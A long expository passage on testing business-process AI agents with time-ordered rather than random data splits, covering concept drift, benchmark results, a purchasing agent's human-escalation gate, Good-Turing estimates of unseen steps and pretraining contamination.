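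Suppose the agent passes an invoice to a person when its confidence is below some threshold. If the tester tries several thresholds on the test months and reports the best result, that result overstates the agent's performance, because the chosen threshold fits the chance features of those months. Choosing between instructions or models on the test months has the same effect. If 20 versions of an agent were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 93% on a test of 400 cases. Hêche and colleagues avoid this by choosing the threshold on a third set of records, between the training and test sets, and fixing it before the test. Once the builder has seen the result on a temporal holdout and changed the agent in response, those months are no longer unseen.

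### Repeated prefixes

A prefix is the first part of a case, such as "create order line, record goods receipt". Many cases begin the same way, so prefixes in the test set often also occur in the training set. In *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) split each of five widely used logs five times at random and once by time, then counted the test prefixes that also occurred in training. More than 80% did in every log, and nearly all did in two.

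Abb and colleagues then built a lookup table that returns the most common next step for each prefix. If a prefix is new, the table uses only its last step. On the two logs with the most repetition, the table was as accurate as a modern neural network, and on the others it was only a few percentage points worse. High scores on these logs are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle anything unfamiliar. They object that the strict splitting of Weytjens and De Weerdt does not help, because it separates periods but leaves the repeated prefixes in place.

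The objection is correct but concerns a different problem. A case that repeats last year's pattern contains no information from the future, and Stritzel and colleagues regard such repetition as expected and valid. Next month's invoices will mostly follow familiar patterns too, so a test set without such patterns would understate how well the agent performs in use. Abb and colleagues also count two prefixes as identical if they have the same steps in the same order, even if the amounts differ. Under a rule that sends invoices above $25,000 to a manager, a $10,000 invoice and a $30,000 one could have the same prefix but need different treatment. For an agent that decides by amount, the true share of repeats is lower than 80%.

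Repetition can still hide poor performance on unfamiliar prefixes, which matters when a process changes. If the agent does worse on those prefixes, a change that makes them more common lowers its overall accuracy, just as the shift from goods to services did in the first section. A tester can foresee this by reporting accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar prefixes separately. A new rule can also require a different next step after a familiar prefix, and an agent that relies on memory will then choose the old step.

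### A rule change in month 11

An invented example shows how much random and time-ordered splits of the same log can differ. The log covers 12 months, with the same number of cases each month, and every case ends in the month it starts. A rule changes at the start of month 11. The agent is right on 95% of cases under the old rule. Under the new rule, it is right on 90% of cases if its training data included some new-rule cases, and on 70% if it didn't.

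In a random 80/20 split, the test set resembles the whole year, so ten twelfths of its cases are old and two twelfths are new. The training set also contains new cases. In a time-ordered 80/20 split, the agent trains only on old cases, and the test set covers the last 2.4 months, from the end of month 10 through month 12.

| Split | Old cases in the test | New cases in the test | Overall accuracy |
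|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5/6, with 95% right | 1/6, with 90% right | 94.2% |
| Time-ordered | 1/6, with 95% right | 5/6, with 70% right | 74.2% |

The 94.2% is an estimate of how well an agent trained on both rules would do on a year's mix of work, five sixths of it under the old rule, which the company will not see again. The 74.2% is an estimate of how well an agent whose training stopped late in month 10 would do over the next 2.4 months, including the last days of the old rule.

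From month 13 on, every case falls under the new rule. If the company retrains the agent on all 12 months, the agent will be right on 90% of cases. If the company deploys the agent from the time-ordered test without changes, that frozen agent will be right on 70%. The random split therefore overestimates the retrained agent's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and the frozen agent's by 24.2 points. The time-ordered split overestimates the frozen agent's accuracy by 4.2 points and underestimates the retrained agent's by 15.8 points. For an agent that nobody updates, the time-ordered split is much more accurate than the random split, but its score is neither the true accuracy nor a lower bound, since the frozen agent does worse.

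Both tests give the right numbers if the tester reports old and new cases separately. With 1,000 cases a month, the random split has about 400 new cases in its test set, enough to estimate the 90% to within about 3 points. The time-ordered split has 2,000, enough to estimate the 70% to within about 2 points. Even if the tester doesn't know that a rule has changed, as at the dermatology clinics where staff noticed nothing, monthly results would still show the drop.

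Moving the cut forward month by month shows how accuracy changes over time. If the agent can learn the rule from one month of new cases, its accuracy in months 8 to 12 is 95%, 95%, 95%, 70% and 90%. The average of 89% obscures both the drop and the recovery. A change of this size lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points until somebody retrains the agent, and retraining recovers 20 of them.

An agent retrained on all 12 months has no unseen records left to test it on. Its 90% figure is inferred from a similar agent trained on less data. The company could instead stop training at the end of month 11, test on month 12 and deploy the exact agent it tested. Or it could retrain on all 12 months and have people check the agent's decisions through month 13 before anyone signs the certificate.

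## How far the two splits disagree

In the invented example, a random split and a time-ordered split of the same log gave accuracies 20 points apart. In real experiments, the difference has ranged from less than one point to an error more than twice as large on one split as on the other, and sometimes the score was higher on the later records.

The size of the gap depends partly on what the experimenter compares. Some experiments test one model both on held-out records from its training period and on later records. The drop in performance then includes any difference in how hard the two periods are. Others train two models, only one of them on any records from the later period, and test both on the same later records. This shows more directly how much training on the new conditions matters. Switching from a random split to a time-ordered one usually changes both the training records and the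 test records.

### Temporal drift matrices

A temporal drift matrix is a table of test scores with one row for each training cutoff and one column for each test period. Holzinger and Colletti divide a dataset's timeline into K periods and train a model fᵢ on everything up to and including period i. They then test each model on every period j:

Mᵢⱼ = performance of fᵢ on records from period j

They hold out a random 30% of each period's records from training. Diagonal cells (j = i) are therefore random-split scores for the latest training period, and cells with j > i are scores on later, unseen periods.

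One of their datasets has 37,921 portraits from American high school yearbooks between 1905 and 2013, each to be labeled male or female. A medium-sized convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier) trained on portraits from every year through 1944 correctly labeled 98.8% of the held-out 1944 portraits, but its accuracy averaged 81.4% across later years. Someone who had tested it only on 1944 portraits would have expected 12 errors per 1,000 later portraits, when the average was 186.

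Averaged over all cutoffs, the largest convolutional network scores about 93% on the diagonal and 79% on later years. The simplest network loses half as much, falling from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that models that fit their own period best also degrade fastest. This describes the losses fairly, but the large convolutional network still has the highest average accuracy on later years of all 21 models, so choosing it for its held-out score would have been a good decision.

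Because these averages include gaps of many decades, they are of little use for a certificate that lasts six months. A second dataset, of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, is divided into half-year periods, and the model predicts each review's star rating from its text. The squared error of one recurrent network, which reads a review word by word, rises 17%, from 0.681 on the diagonal to 0.797 on later periods. On a third task, sorting scientific preprints into seven subjects, most types of model drop only about 3 points from 97 or 98.

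### A benchmark whose winner changed

*From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compares seven models on four datasets. The models forecast how far something will spread, such as how many more citations a paper will receive given its early ones. On citation data from the American Physical Society, CasFlow had the lowest error under a random split, 1.058. Under a time-ordered split, its error was 2.659 and it dropped to fifth place. The errors of all seven models rose by between 38% and 151%.

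The change of winner is modest, since CasFlow had led by only 0.008 under the random split and the new winner, CasTemp, is Peng and colleagues' own model. On the other three datasets, CasTemp won under both splits, though the ranking of the other models changed.

The two splits also set different tasks, which complicates the comparison. Under the random split, the model uses data from a fixed time after each paper's publication to predict what happens to that paper in the next period. Under the time-ordered split, it uses data on all active papers, old and new, from one five-year window to predict the next five years. The rise in error therefore reflects both the effect of time and a different, perhaps harder, task. Overlap between the people in the training and test sets probably doesn't explain the rise, since the overlap was lower under the random split (7%) than under the time-ordered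 one (18%).

### Intrusion detection

Intrusion detectors search records of computer activity for signs of an attack. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested three published detectors and one of their own on four datasets. They kept the last period of each dataset for the test and fixed the models and alarm thresholds without looking at it. They also tried a simple list of the program names and paths in the training data, raising an alarm for anything not on the list. The list had the best F1 score on all four datasets. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct.)

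The winning scores were low, between 0.006 and 0.273. On one dataset, Guerra and colleagues' own model scored 0.251 against the list's 0.273, and a lower alarm threshold would have raised it to 0.623. But they found that threshold by trying several on the test period, which a company could not do before deployment. The study has no random split for comparison, so it shows that sophisticated models can do badly on a strict test but not how much of this is due to time order.

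*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) directly compares the two splits on network traffic and finds a small gap. Switching from a random split to a time-ordered one lowers the share of familiar attacks detected from 100% to 99.5% for a random forest, from 100% to 99.8% for XGBoost (another method based on decision trees), and from 99.9% to 96.2% for a neural network. False alarms rise from 1.0% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. The test traffic comes from later in the same recordings, so conditions had little time to change. Part of the gap probably comes from near-identical records of a single attack, which a random split puts in both the training and test data. Even so, the neural network misses 38 attacks in 1,000 with the time-ordered split, compared with 1 in 1,000 with the random split.

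Putting a test in time order can also change which attacks it includes. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines a standard setup in which one test day comes before some of the training days. Removing that day corrects the order, and which of two detectors then looks better depends on which saved version of each model is used. But the removed day contained one of the attacks, so the result can't be attributed to the change in order.

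Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, examined 18 studies of datasets for industrial control systems. Fewer than half applied disciplined train/test partitioning, and none reported testing on a continuous stream of data.

### Earlier tests on the same later records

Security researchers worried about this before the recent work. TESSERACT, for example, is a well-known 2019 framework for testing malware classifiers in time order.

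In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) collected datasets that change over time. For each task, they trained one model only on records from before a cutoff and another on records from all periods, then tested both on records from after the cutoff.

| Task | Trained on earlier records | Trained on all periods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of student in yearbook portrait | 82.0 | 94.6 | +12.6 |
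| Land use in satellite image | 54.1 | 57.8 | +3.7 |
| Death in hospital | 72.9 | 91.0 | +18.1 |
| Readmission within 15 days | 61.3 | 57.2 | −4.1 |
| Topic of news headline | 70.4 | 78.1 | +7.7 |
| Subject of scientific preprint | 45.9 | 52.1 | +6.2 |

The scores are percentages correct, except for hospital deaths, where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The 82.0 for portraits is the same score that Yao and colleagues report elsewhere for a different training method. They report 79.5 for ordinary training, which would make the difference 15.1 points.

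These gaps are probably larger than typical ones, since Yao and colleagues specifically chose datasets on which models did much worse over time. Adding records from the later periods probably also made the training sets larger, which helps by itself.

In predicting readmissions, the model trained on earlier records was right 73.0% of the time on held-out patients from its own period and 61.3% of the time on later patients. Adding later patients to the training data did not help, although the drop looks like ordinary drift. Readmissions may have become harder for any model to predict, or this may have been chance, since the 61.3% had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three runs. In either case, a drop on later records doesn't prove that newer training data would fix it.

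Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, ran a cleaner experiment on staff decisions. Moderators at a large German newspaper had approved or rejected 256,173 reader comments between November 2018 and June 2020. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from before the last eight months of that period and another on an equal number of comments from the whole period. They tested both on the same comments from the last eight months, which they had left out of both training sets. The F1 score was 0.590 for the first classifier and 0.632 for the second.

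The difference averaged about 0.04 from November to February and 0.10 from March to June, when the pandemic brought many new words into the comments. Between November and June, the classifier trained on old comments lost 0.182 and the other lost 0.121. So a classifier that had seen comments from those months still declined about two thirds as much. This may be because only a third of its training comments came from the test period. The later comments may also have been harder to judge.

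In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the record into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on all the others. Scores fell by up to 0.31 when the test block came later than the training block, but by little or nothing when it came earlier. They suggest that news coverage builds on older stories, so a classifier trained on recent comments has still learned the old vocabulary. This asymmetry matters for random splits because many of their test records are older than much of the training data.

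### Lower scores and different rankings

Lower scores on a time-ordered split affect whether an agent should be certified, and a different ranking affects which agent to choose. Suppose a company requires 90% accuracy, and a random split gives agent A 96% and agent B 94%. If the time-ordered scores are 89% and 87%, the company was right to prefer A but should certify neither. If they are 89% and 91%, the company was wrong to prefer A, because only B meets the requirement.

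The main evidence on rankings comes from *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024), a collection of eight datasets from industrial uses such as loans, insurance and delivery times. Methods ranked differently on time-ordered splits than on random ones, and XGBoost's lead over other methods shrank. According to the summary in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025), simple neural networks held up fairly well, while retrieval-based methods, which predict from the most similar past records, did markedly worse. An invoice agent that looks up how clerks treated similar invoices might have the same weakness.

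Researchers often can't check this on public data. Rubachev and colleagues reviewed 100 datasets from existing benchmarks. Excluding those with other defects, they judged that 53 might contain drift, but only 15 had timestamps that would allow a time-ordered split.

Model rankings may change more when the models have to predict further into the future. In Holzinger and Colletti's Amazon data, a recurrent network trained on reviews from the first half of 2014 had a lower error on held-out reviews than a simpler network that ignores word order (0.790 against 0.836), but a higher error on later reviews (1.073 against 0.972). When both networks trained on reviews through the first half of 2020, the recurrent network had the lower error on both held-out and later reviews. It also had more training data by then, so the shorter horizon may not be the only reason its lead held.

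### The case for random validation splits

Cai and Ye found that choosing the validation set at random can produce better models for later data. A builder uses the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues take it from the latest records before the test period. Cai and Ye kept the same later test set but divided the earlier records between training and validation at random, and performance on the test set improved by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods. Because they still tested on later records, this result does not contradict the case for a time-ordered test split.

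They point to two weaknesses of the usual time-ordered validation set:

- Training lag is the time between the training records and the test records. If a company has ten months of records before the test and uses months 9 and 10 for validation, the model never trains on the two most recent months. Cai and Ye moved the training records closer to the test period while keeping the same validation and test sets, which improved performance by 1.62% on average across three methods.
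- Validation bias arises because the validation records are closer in time to the training records than the test records are. The builder then chooses settings that suit a small amount of drift, but the model faces more. A validation set at a more realistic distance improved performance by 0.59%.

Random validation clearly reduces the lag. Whether it reduces the bias is less clear, since the validation records come from the same weeks as the training records. It also makes results much less stable, raising the standard deviation between runs by 154% on average. Cai and Ye get the same 2.18% benefit from a time-based split that trains on the most recent records and validates on the oldest, and this raises the standard deviation by only 17%.

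These findings don't support using random splits to report a score. Cai and Ye had to test every model on later data to tell that random validation helped. A company can likewise set aside its last two months for the test and divide the first ten however it likes while building the agent. Guerra and colleagues similarly draw training and validation data from the same earlier pool and keep only the test period strictly separate. Another way to remove the lag is to choose the settings and then retrain on all the earlier records, as Yao and colleagues do.

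The finding weakens one conclusion from *TabReD*. Retrieval-based methods gained most from random validation, and the ranking moved back toward the one seen on ordinary benchmarks. So some of the change in rankings came from how Rubachev and colleagues trained the models, not from an unavoidable weakness under drift.

### Lucky and unlucky cuts

A single time-ordered test can make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on the cutoff date. In the yearbook data, when training stopped in 1944, all 21 models scored between 8 and 25 percentage points lower on later years than on held-out portraits from 1944. When training stopped in 1978, 18 of the 21 did better on later years. The medium-sized convolutional network fell from 98.8% to 81.4% with the 1944 cutoff but rose from 86.8% to 88.8% with the 1978 one. Portraits from around 1978 seem to have been unusually hard to classify, so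 the later ones were easier by comparison.

Peng and colleagues tested eight models on artificial data. All eight had lower errors under the time-ordered split than under the random one when the test items spread in the same pattern as the training items, and higher errors when the patterns differed.

The newspaper's comments show how much the length of the test can matter too. Justen and colleagues would have found an average monthly difference of about 0.03 between the classifiers if they had stopped in January 2020, and 0.10 if they had tested only on March to June. An invoice agent tested in a quiet spring could look just as safe before a new tax rule arrives in summer. Repeating the test with several cuts, as described in the previous section, shows how much the result depends on the dates, but it can't include a kind of change that is absent from the records.

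### Agents and business event logs

The models in these experiments produce a label, a number or an alarm. None is an agent that works through a case with tools, and none of the datasets is a business event log. The newspaper's comments come closest, because they record what staff decided in individual cases. The next section covers a closer example, a purchasing agent tested on later cases.

The evidence on event logs in the previous section is indirect and mixed. Käppel and colleagues' results suggest that old cases can make a model's predictions worse, but Abb and colleagues' count of repeated prefixes suggests that the choice of split may make little difference to an average next-step score.

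It is hard to guess whether agents would show a larger or smaller gap than these models. Pretraining gives language models broad knowledge, which might make them less dependent on one period's records. Holzinger and Colletti offer some support for this. On the yearbook data, pretrained image models lost 8 to 10 points on average, compared with 12 to 14 for convolutional networks trained only on the portraits. But with the 1944 cutoff the pretrained models lost more (21 points against 17), and on the preprints two pretrained language models lost about 7 points while most others lost about 3. These models are also far smaller than the ones behind today's agents.

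Agents also make several decisions per case, so a small gap in accuracy per decision can become a larger gap per case. Suppose an agent makes five independent decisions about each invoice and must get all five right. If its accuracy per decision falls from 99% to 97% on later records, the share of invoices it handles correctly falls from 95% to 86%.

An organization could measure the gap for its own agent by using the newspaper experiment's design. It would build two copies of the agent with the same number of example cases, taking one copy's examples from before a cutoff and the other's from the whole period. It would then test both on the same later cases, excluding any used as examples, and compare the results month by month. This would take fairly little work for an agent that learns from examples in its instructions, because the organization wouldn't have to retrain the underlying model.

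## A purchasing agent tested on later cases

In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) tested a simple agent on the paint company's real purchasing log from the first section. They built the agent from older cases, used the same cases to predict how well it would do, and compared the prediction with the agent's choices in later cases.

The agent is a table of what people and automated systems did next in each situation, and it chooses whatever they did most often. It contains no language model, which may be less of a handicap than it sounds. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) compared a similar table, based only on the latest step, with language models of up to 4 billion parameters on seven logs. The language models predicted the next step better on only two logs, neither of which was the purchasing log. But these models received the steps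 as codes instead of words, so they could make little use of what they had learned about invoices. A current agent that reads the documents has information that neither the table nor these models had.

### The table and the gate

Pal and Bhattacharya describe each situation by a state s with five parts: the latest step, the type of item, whether the goods receipt must come before the invoice, a band for the value, and whether a person or an automated system did the latest step. An action a is the next step in the log. If N(s) is the number of times state s occurs and N(s, a) the number of times action a follows it, the empirical policy is

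π(a|s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

The agent picks the action with the largest share. That share, m(s), is also the agent's predicted accuracy in state s.

Some combinations of state and action are rare, so the past says little about them. The state-action blind mass is the share of all decisions that belong to combinations with fewer than τ examples:

B(τ) = (sum of N(s, a) over all pairs with N(s, a) < τ) / (total number of decisions)

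An escalation gate then determines which decisions go to a person. The agent hands over a decision if any of these conditions holds:

- The state is rare: N(s) < τ.
- The next step is ambiguous: H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) · log₂ π(a|s) is above a threshold h₀. H is the entropy, measured in bits. It is 0 if the same step always follows, 1 if two steps are equally common, and 2 if four are.
- The state involves a lot of money: w(s) = log(1 + V(s)) / log(1 + V_max) is above a threshold w₀, where V(s) is the average value recorded in that state and V_max is the highest such average.

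Pal and Bhattacharya set τ to 50 and w₀ to 0.6, and varied h₀. The value limit is stricter than 0.6 suggests because it uses logarithms. If the most valuable state averaged €1 million, every state averaging more than about €4,000 would go to a person.

For a small example, take an invented log of 1,000 decisions in three states, all below the value limit:

| Latest step | What came next | Decisions | Entropy | Who decides |
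|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice recorded | Clear invoice 760 times, remove payment block 40 times | 800 | 0.29 bits | Agent |
| Price changed | Five different steps, 34 times each | 170 | 2.32 bits | Person (ambiguous) |
| Goods receipt canceled | New goods receipt 30 times | 30 | 0 bits | Person (rare) |

With τ = 50 and h₀ = 2, the agent makes 80% of the decisions, and its predicted accuracy is 760/800 = 95%. The blind mass is (40 + 170 + 30) / 1,000 = 24%. Counting rare states but not rare actions within common states would give 3%.

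The example also shows a weakness of the gate. The 40 removed payment blocks count toward the blind mass, but the gate depends on N(s), which is 800 here, so the agent clears all of these invoices without a person seeing them. This probably matters in the real log, since Weytjens and Weber found that models with high accuracy on it had a very low F1 score when rare steps counted as much as common ones. The models had learned the common steps but learned little about the rest.

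On the full purchasing log, describing states only by the latest step gives 42 states, while the five-part description gives 668 states and 3,262 state-action pairs. Under the five-part description, 12.5% of decisions fall in pairs with fewer than 1,000 examples, though only 4.6% fall in states with fewer than 1,000. Pal and Bhattacharya emphasize the 12.5%, but that figure includes pairs with as many as 900 examples, which are plenty for learning what usually comes next. At a threshold of 50, the blind mass is 1.65%. Ambiguity is a bigger obstacle. After a change of approval on one kind of high-value order, for example, the entropy of the next step is 3.07 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally common steps.

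### Results on later cases

Pal and Bhattacharya sorted the cases by completion time, built the table from the first 201,387 and ran the agent on the last 50,347. At each decision the agent received the recorded state, and its choice counted as correct if it matched the next recorded step. After a mismatch, the case continued as recorded.

| Entropy threshold | Step accuracy, predicted | Step accuracy, realized | Safe completion, predicted | Safe completion, realized | Correct without a person | Human decisions per case |
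|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 72.1% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2.0 bits | 67.5% | 63.7% | 40.4% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 65.4% | 61.5% | 35.4% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

Step accuracy covers only the decisions the agent makes itself. A case counts as safely completed if all of those decisions match the record, and decisions by people automatically count as correct.

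At 2.0 bits, 42.3% of later cases never reach a person, but only 16.1% both avoid review and match the record throughout. So in 26.2% of cases, the agent departs from the record at least once and no person reviews the case. If most of these departures were real errors, no company should let this agent work alone.

Loosening the gate from 1.5 to 2.25 bits saves 1.12 human decisions per case but lowers safe completion by 10.4 percentage points, which is about one more case with a mismatch for every 11 human decisions saved. Much of the change happens at a few frequently visited states. Only 33 states have an entropy between 1.5 and 2.0 bits and meet the other two conditions. They account for 13.4% of later decisions, but 69.1% of later cases pass through at least one of them.

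### Why the predictions missed in opposite directions

The prediction for single steps was 3.8 points too high at the 2.0-bit threshold, and at most 4.0 points too high at any threshold tried. Part of this gap would occur even if nothing had changed, because the agent picks the step that was most common in its training data, and some steps lead only by luck. If two steps are equally likely to follow a state, the more common one in 50 examples will have an average share of about 55.6%, but the agent will be right only 50% of the time. With 1,000 examples, the excess shrinks to about 1.3 points. More than 95% of the decisions in the full log come from states with at least 1,000 examples, so luck probably explains well under half of the gap.

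The rest would then come from a difference between the earlier and later cases. If Pal and Bhattacharya averaged m(s) over the later decisions, as their formula for whole cases does, the prediction already allows for some states becoming more common, and the remaining difference is in which steps follow a given state. That resembles concept drift, but the state leaves out the supplier, the department and most of the case's history. If a supplier whose invoices often need correcting sends more invoices, the steps that follow "invoice recorded" will change even though the company treats every supplier as before.

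The predicted rate of safe completion for whole cases was 9.2 points too low. Pal and Bhattacharya calculate it by multiplying the predicted accuracies of the decisions in each case, counting each decision that goes to a person as 1, and averaging the products over all cases. Multiplying treats the decisions in a case as independent. They attribute the error to correct choices clustering within cases, because a case that stays on the usual route tends to remain predictable.

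Suppose every case has four decisions. Half of the cases are routine, and the agent gets each decision in them right 95% of the time. The other half are irregular, and it gets each decision right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 67.5%, so multiplying would put the share of cases with four correct decisions at 0.675⁴ = 21%. The true share is ½ · 0.95⁴ + ½ · 0.40⁴ = 42%. It is higher because the errors are concentrated in the irregular cases, so more of the routine cases have none.

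The two errors partly cancel because overestimating step accuracy raises the prediction for whole cases. Pal and Bhattacharya call the case-level prediction conservative, which is true of this test, but a certifier shouldn't count on that when a process changes. Suppose the agent gets all five decisions right in every case until the company adds a mandatory check that the agent doesn't know about. It then gets one decision wrong in every case. Step accuracy is now 80%, so multiplying across the five decisions predicts that 33% of cases will have no errors, when in fact every case has one.

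### How much of the gap comes from change

The study splits the log at only one point in time and has no random split for comparison. If a random split of the same log also gave a gap of 3.8 points, process drift would not explain the gap. If a random split gave no gap, the 3.8 points would be due to some difference in the later cases, though not necessarily a change in the process.

Sorting by completion time makes the two groups of cases differ in other ways. The training part lacks slow cases that began shortly before the cut. The later cases average 6.5 events, against 6.3 in the training part, and seem to contain more difficult decisions. At the 2.0-bit threshold, the gate leaves 72.2% of decisions in the full log to the agent, but only about 60% in the later cases, based on their 2.26 human decisions per case. The later work may have been more irregular, or a few frequently visited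 states may lie close to the threshold and have crossed it when the entropy was calculated from the training cases alone.

The timing of the cases could also hide drift. *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay* (Porter, Masse and colleagues, 2019), an entry in the contest for which the company released the log, found that completed cases in the largest category took a median of 77 days. Many of the later cases must therefore have begun before the cut, so their first decisions come from the same months as the training data. If a rule changed just after the cut, these decisions would reduce the change's effect on the agent's score.

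Porter and colleagues counted 54,582 cases, or 22%, that had not reached their final step, which is normally the clearing of an invoice. The two parts of Pal and Bhattacharya's split add up to all 251,734 cases, so they include the unfinished ones. For an unfinished case, "completion" means only the last event before the data end, so an agent can complete it safely without ever deciding on the payment. If the share of unfinished cases differs between the two parts, as seems likely, that alone would shift the results.

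How researchers prepare a log can greatly affect test results. *Enhancing the Reliability of Model Evaluations in Predictive Process Monitoring* (van Rooijen, 2025) retested published models on logs with biases of this kind removed. The models did much worse than their developers had reported, and none beat a simple median at predicting the remaining time of a case.

The scoring rule is another difficulty because it treats whatever people did as correct. In most order lines where the invoice may come before the goods, the goods arrived first or at the same time, so nobody needed to remove a payment block. Porter and colleagues found that people removed one anyway in 21% of these cases, and that the median time to payment was 91 days with this step and 72 without. In those cases, the rule marks an agent wrong for skipping the step. If clerks gave up the habit in the autumn, the same agent's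 score would rise, even though the agent had not improved and no rule had changed. A later section covers the general limits of such replay tests.

The prediction from older cases came within 4 points of the agent's accuracy on later ones, over a period of months in one company. That is encouraging for a certificate that covers a short period, provided nothing larger changes. However, the 3.8-point gap does not measure drift or set an upper limit on it. Cases that began before the cut could hide some drift, while slow cases and an optimistic prediction could create a gap even if there were no drift.

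### The Good-Turing estimate and a new step

Blind mass has another limit, which is that it leaves out anything that has never happened. A pair with no examples has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. In a companion paper, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, point to a classic remedy, the Good-Turing estimate. It puts the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen at

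f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. In the sequence A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E, an example from *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, only D and E occur once, so the estimate is 2/9, or 22%. (In their experiments, Pal and colleagues calculate blind-spot mass from plain frequencies instead, which put the probability of an unseen kind at zero.)

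Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why the estimate works. Each observation is removed in turn, and it counts as a surprise if its kind doesn't occur among the others. The fraction of observations that count as surprises is exactly f₁/n. Each removed observation stands in for the next one, which is valid if all of them are independent draws from one distribution. Pal and colleagues state this assumption and treat monitoring for change as a separate task.

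The assumption fails when the company adds a new process step. Suppose a log has 1,000 steps up to the end of October, and five kinds of step occur exactly once. The estimated probability that the next step is of an unseen kind is 5/1,000 = 0.5%. On 1 November the company begins to require a signed confirmation for services, and confirmations make up 20% of all steps from then on. The true probability is now just over 20%, about 40 times the estimate. More records from before November would not fix this, because none of them would contain a confirmation. With a million such records, the estimate might drop to 0.01%, while the true probability would still be about 20%.

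Adding the new records hardly helps. The first confirmation raises f₁ from five to six, and the estimate becomes 6/1,001, or 0.6%. The second lowers f₁ to five again, because confirmations are no longer a kind seen only once. The estimate therefore never shows that a fifth of the work has changed. A blind mass with τ = 50 responds for a little longer, but in a log of 1.6 million events, 49 confirmations are only 0.003% of the total. *Determining Window Sizes* counts only recent events and adjusts the number counted so that steps from an old version of the process drop out. The estimate then describes the current process better, but it still can't predict a step that nobody has taken yet.

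Independence is also doubtful when the process doesn't change, because events in a log come in runs. In the purchasing log, 15.7% of transitions repeat the previous step, and a service entry sheet is followed by another one 85% of the time. Pananjady and colleagues prove that when runs are long enough, the Good-Turing estimate can stay far too low however much data there is. In their example, each observation repeats the previous one with high probability and otherwise comes from an enormous set of equally likely kinds. Most kinds remain unseen, but those that appear usually do so several times in a row, so few are seen exactly once. Their correction removes each observation together with a window of its neighbors. It works for data with runs, but only if the process generating the data stays the same.

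Runs also affect the gate. Its threshold of 50 examples counts events, and the longest case in the log has 990, so a single unusual order line could make a state look well supported. Requiring examples from 50 different orders would be safer.

### Tests that would isolate drift

The easiest useful test uses only the 201,387 older cases. A tester would divide them at random, keeping whole orders together (ICPM counts 76,349 orders, so each has about three lines), build the table from one part, and compare predicted and realized accuracy on the other. Repeating this with several random divisions would show how large the gap is when both parts cover the same period. If it were 1 point, the remaining 2.8 points would need another explanation.

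The next step is to repeat the newspaper experiment from the previous section with two tables, one built from cases before the cut and the other from the whole period, and to test both on the same mix of slow, unfinished and irregular cases. Building the tables should be quick, since Weytjens and Weber needed only one or two seconds to build theirs for a log.

The tester could distinguish process drift from effects of the log's end by building one table from cases completed by the end of June and scoring it separately on each later month's decisions. A month-by-month decline in accuracy would suggest gradual or incremental drift, while a single drop would suggest sudden drift. If accuracy fell only in the last weeks, the unfinished cases would be the more likely cause. The tester should also repeat the comparison within one supplier and one type of item, to check that a change in the mix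 of orders isn't causing the pattern.

A tester needs a longer log to tell lasting changes from seasonal ones. *Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining* (2020) used 70,774 purchases by a large German company from 2016 to 2018, in time order, to predict delivery times. With three years of data, a tester could compare one December with the next.

Planting a change of known date and size would also help. Suppose the tester edits a copy of the log so that from 1 October every service invoice needs a signed confirmation before payment. The state "invoice recorded" is still common and its usual next step is still clear, so the gate leaves the decision to the agent, which pays the invoice. In the replay, the case then moves on to the recorded confirmation. That state has no past examples, so the gate calls a person and appears to have caught the change one step late. In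 live use, the agent would have paid already and the case would never have reached the new state. New rules often apply to situations that look familiar, and the gate does not protect against mistakes there.

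## What past records cannot show about an agent

A time-ordered split keeps later records out of an agent's training examples, but it can't control what data the underlying language model was trained on before the company began to use it. Past records also show only what people did, and nothing in them reacts to the agent. Other tests fill some of these gaps. In shadow running, the agent works on live cases and records what it would do, while people make the real decisions. A simulation puts the agent in an artificial workplace, where its mistakes do no harm. In a staged rollout, the agent acts for real on a small share of cases, and the company raises the share if the results are good.

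### What the model has already read

Suppose a company tests its invoice agent on records from March to May 2026, and the model's pretraining data included web pages from those months. Those pages may have reported that a supplier went bankrupt in April or that a tariff changed in May. The pretraining data won't include such information about the months after deployment, so the test overstates how well the agent will perform.

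Most evidence on this problem comes from finance, where researchers run backtests, asking a model for forecasts as of a past date and comparing them with what happened. Testing only on events after a model's stated training cutoff may not prevent it from already knowing the outcomes, because stated cutoffs are unreliable. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month and estimated when their accuracy settled at a lower level. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this happened in June 2026, four months after the stated cutoff of 16 February, though the estimate could be off by up to three months. For GPT-6 Astra it was also June, against a stated cutoff of 30 April. When a vendor publishes more than one date, a tester should use the later one. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge up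 to February 2025 but that its training data run to July 2025.

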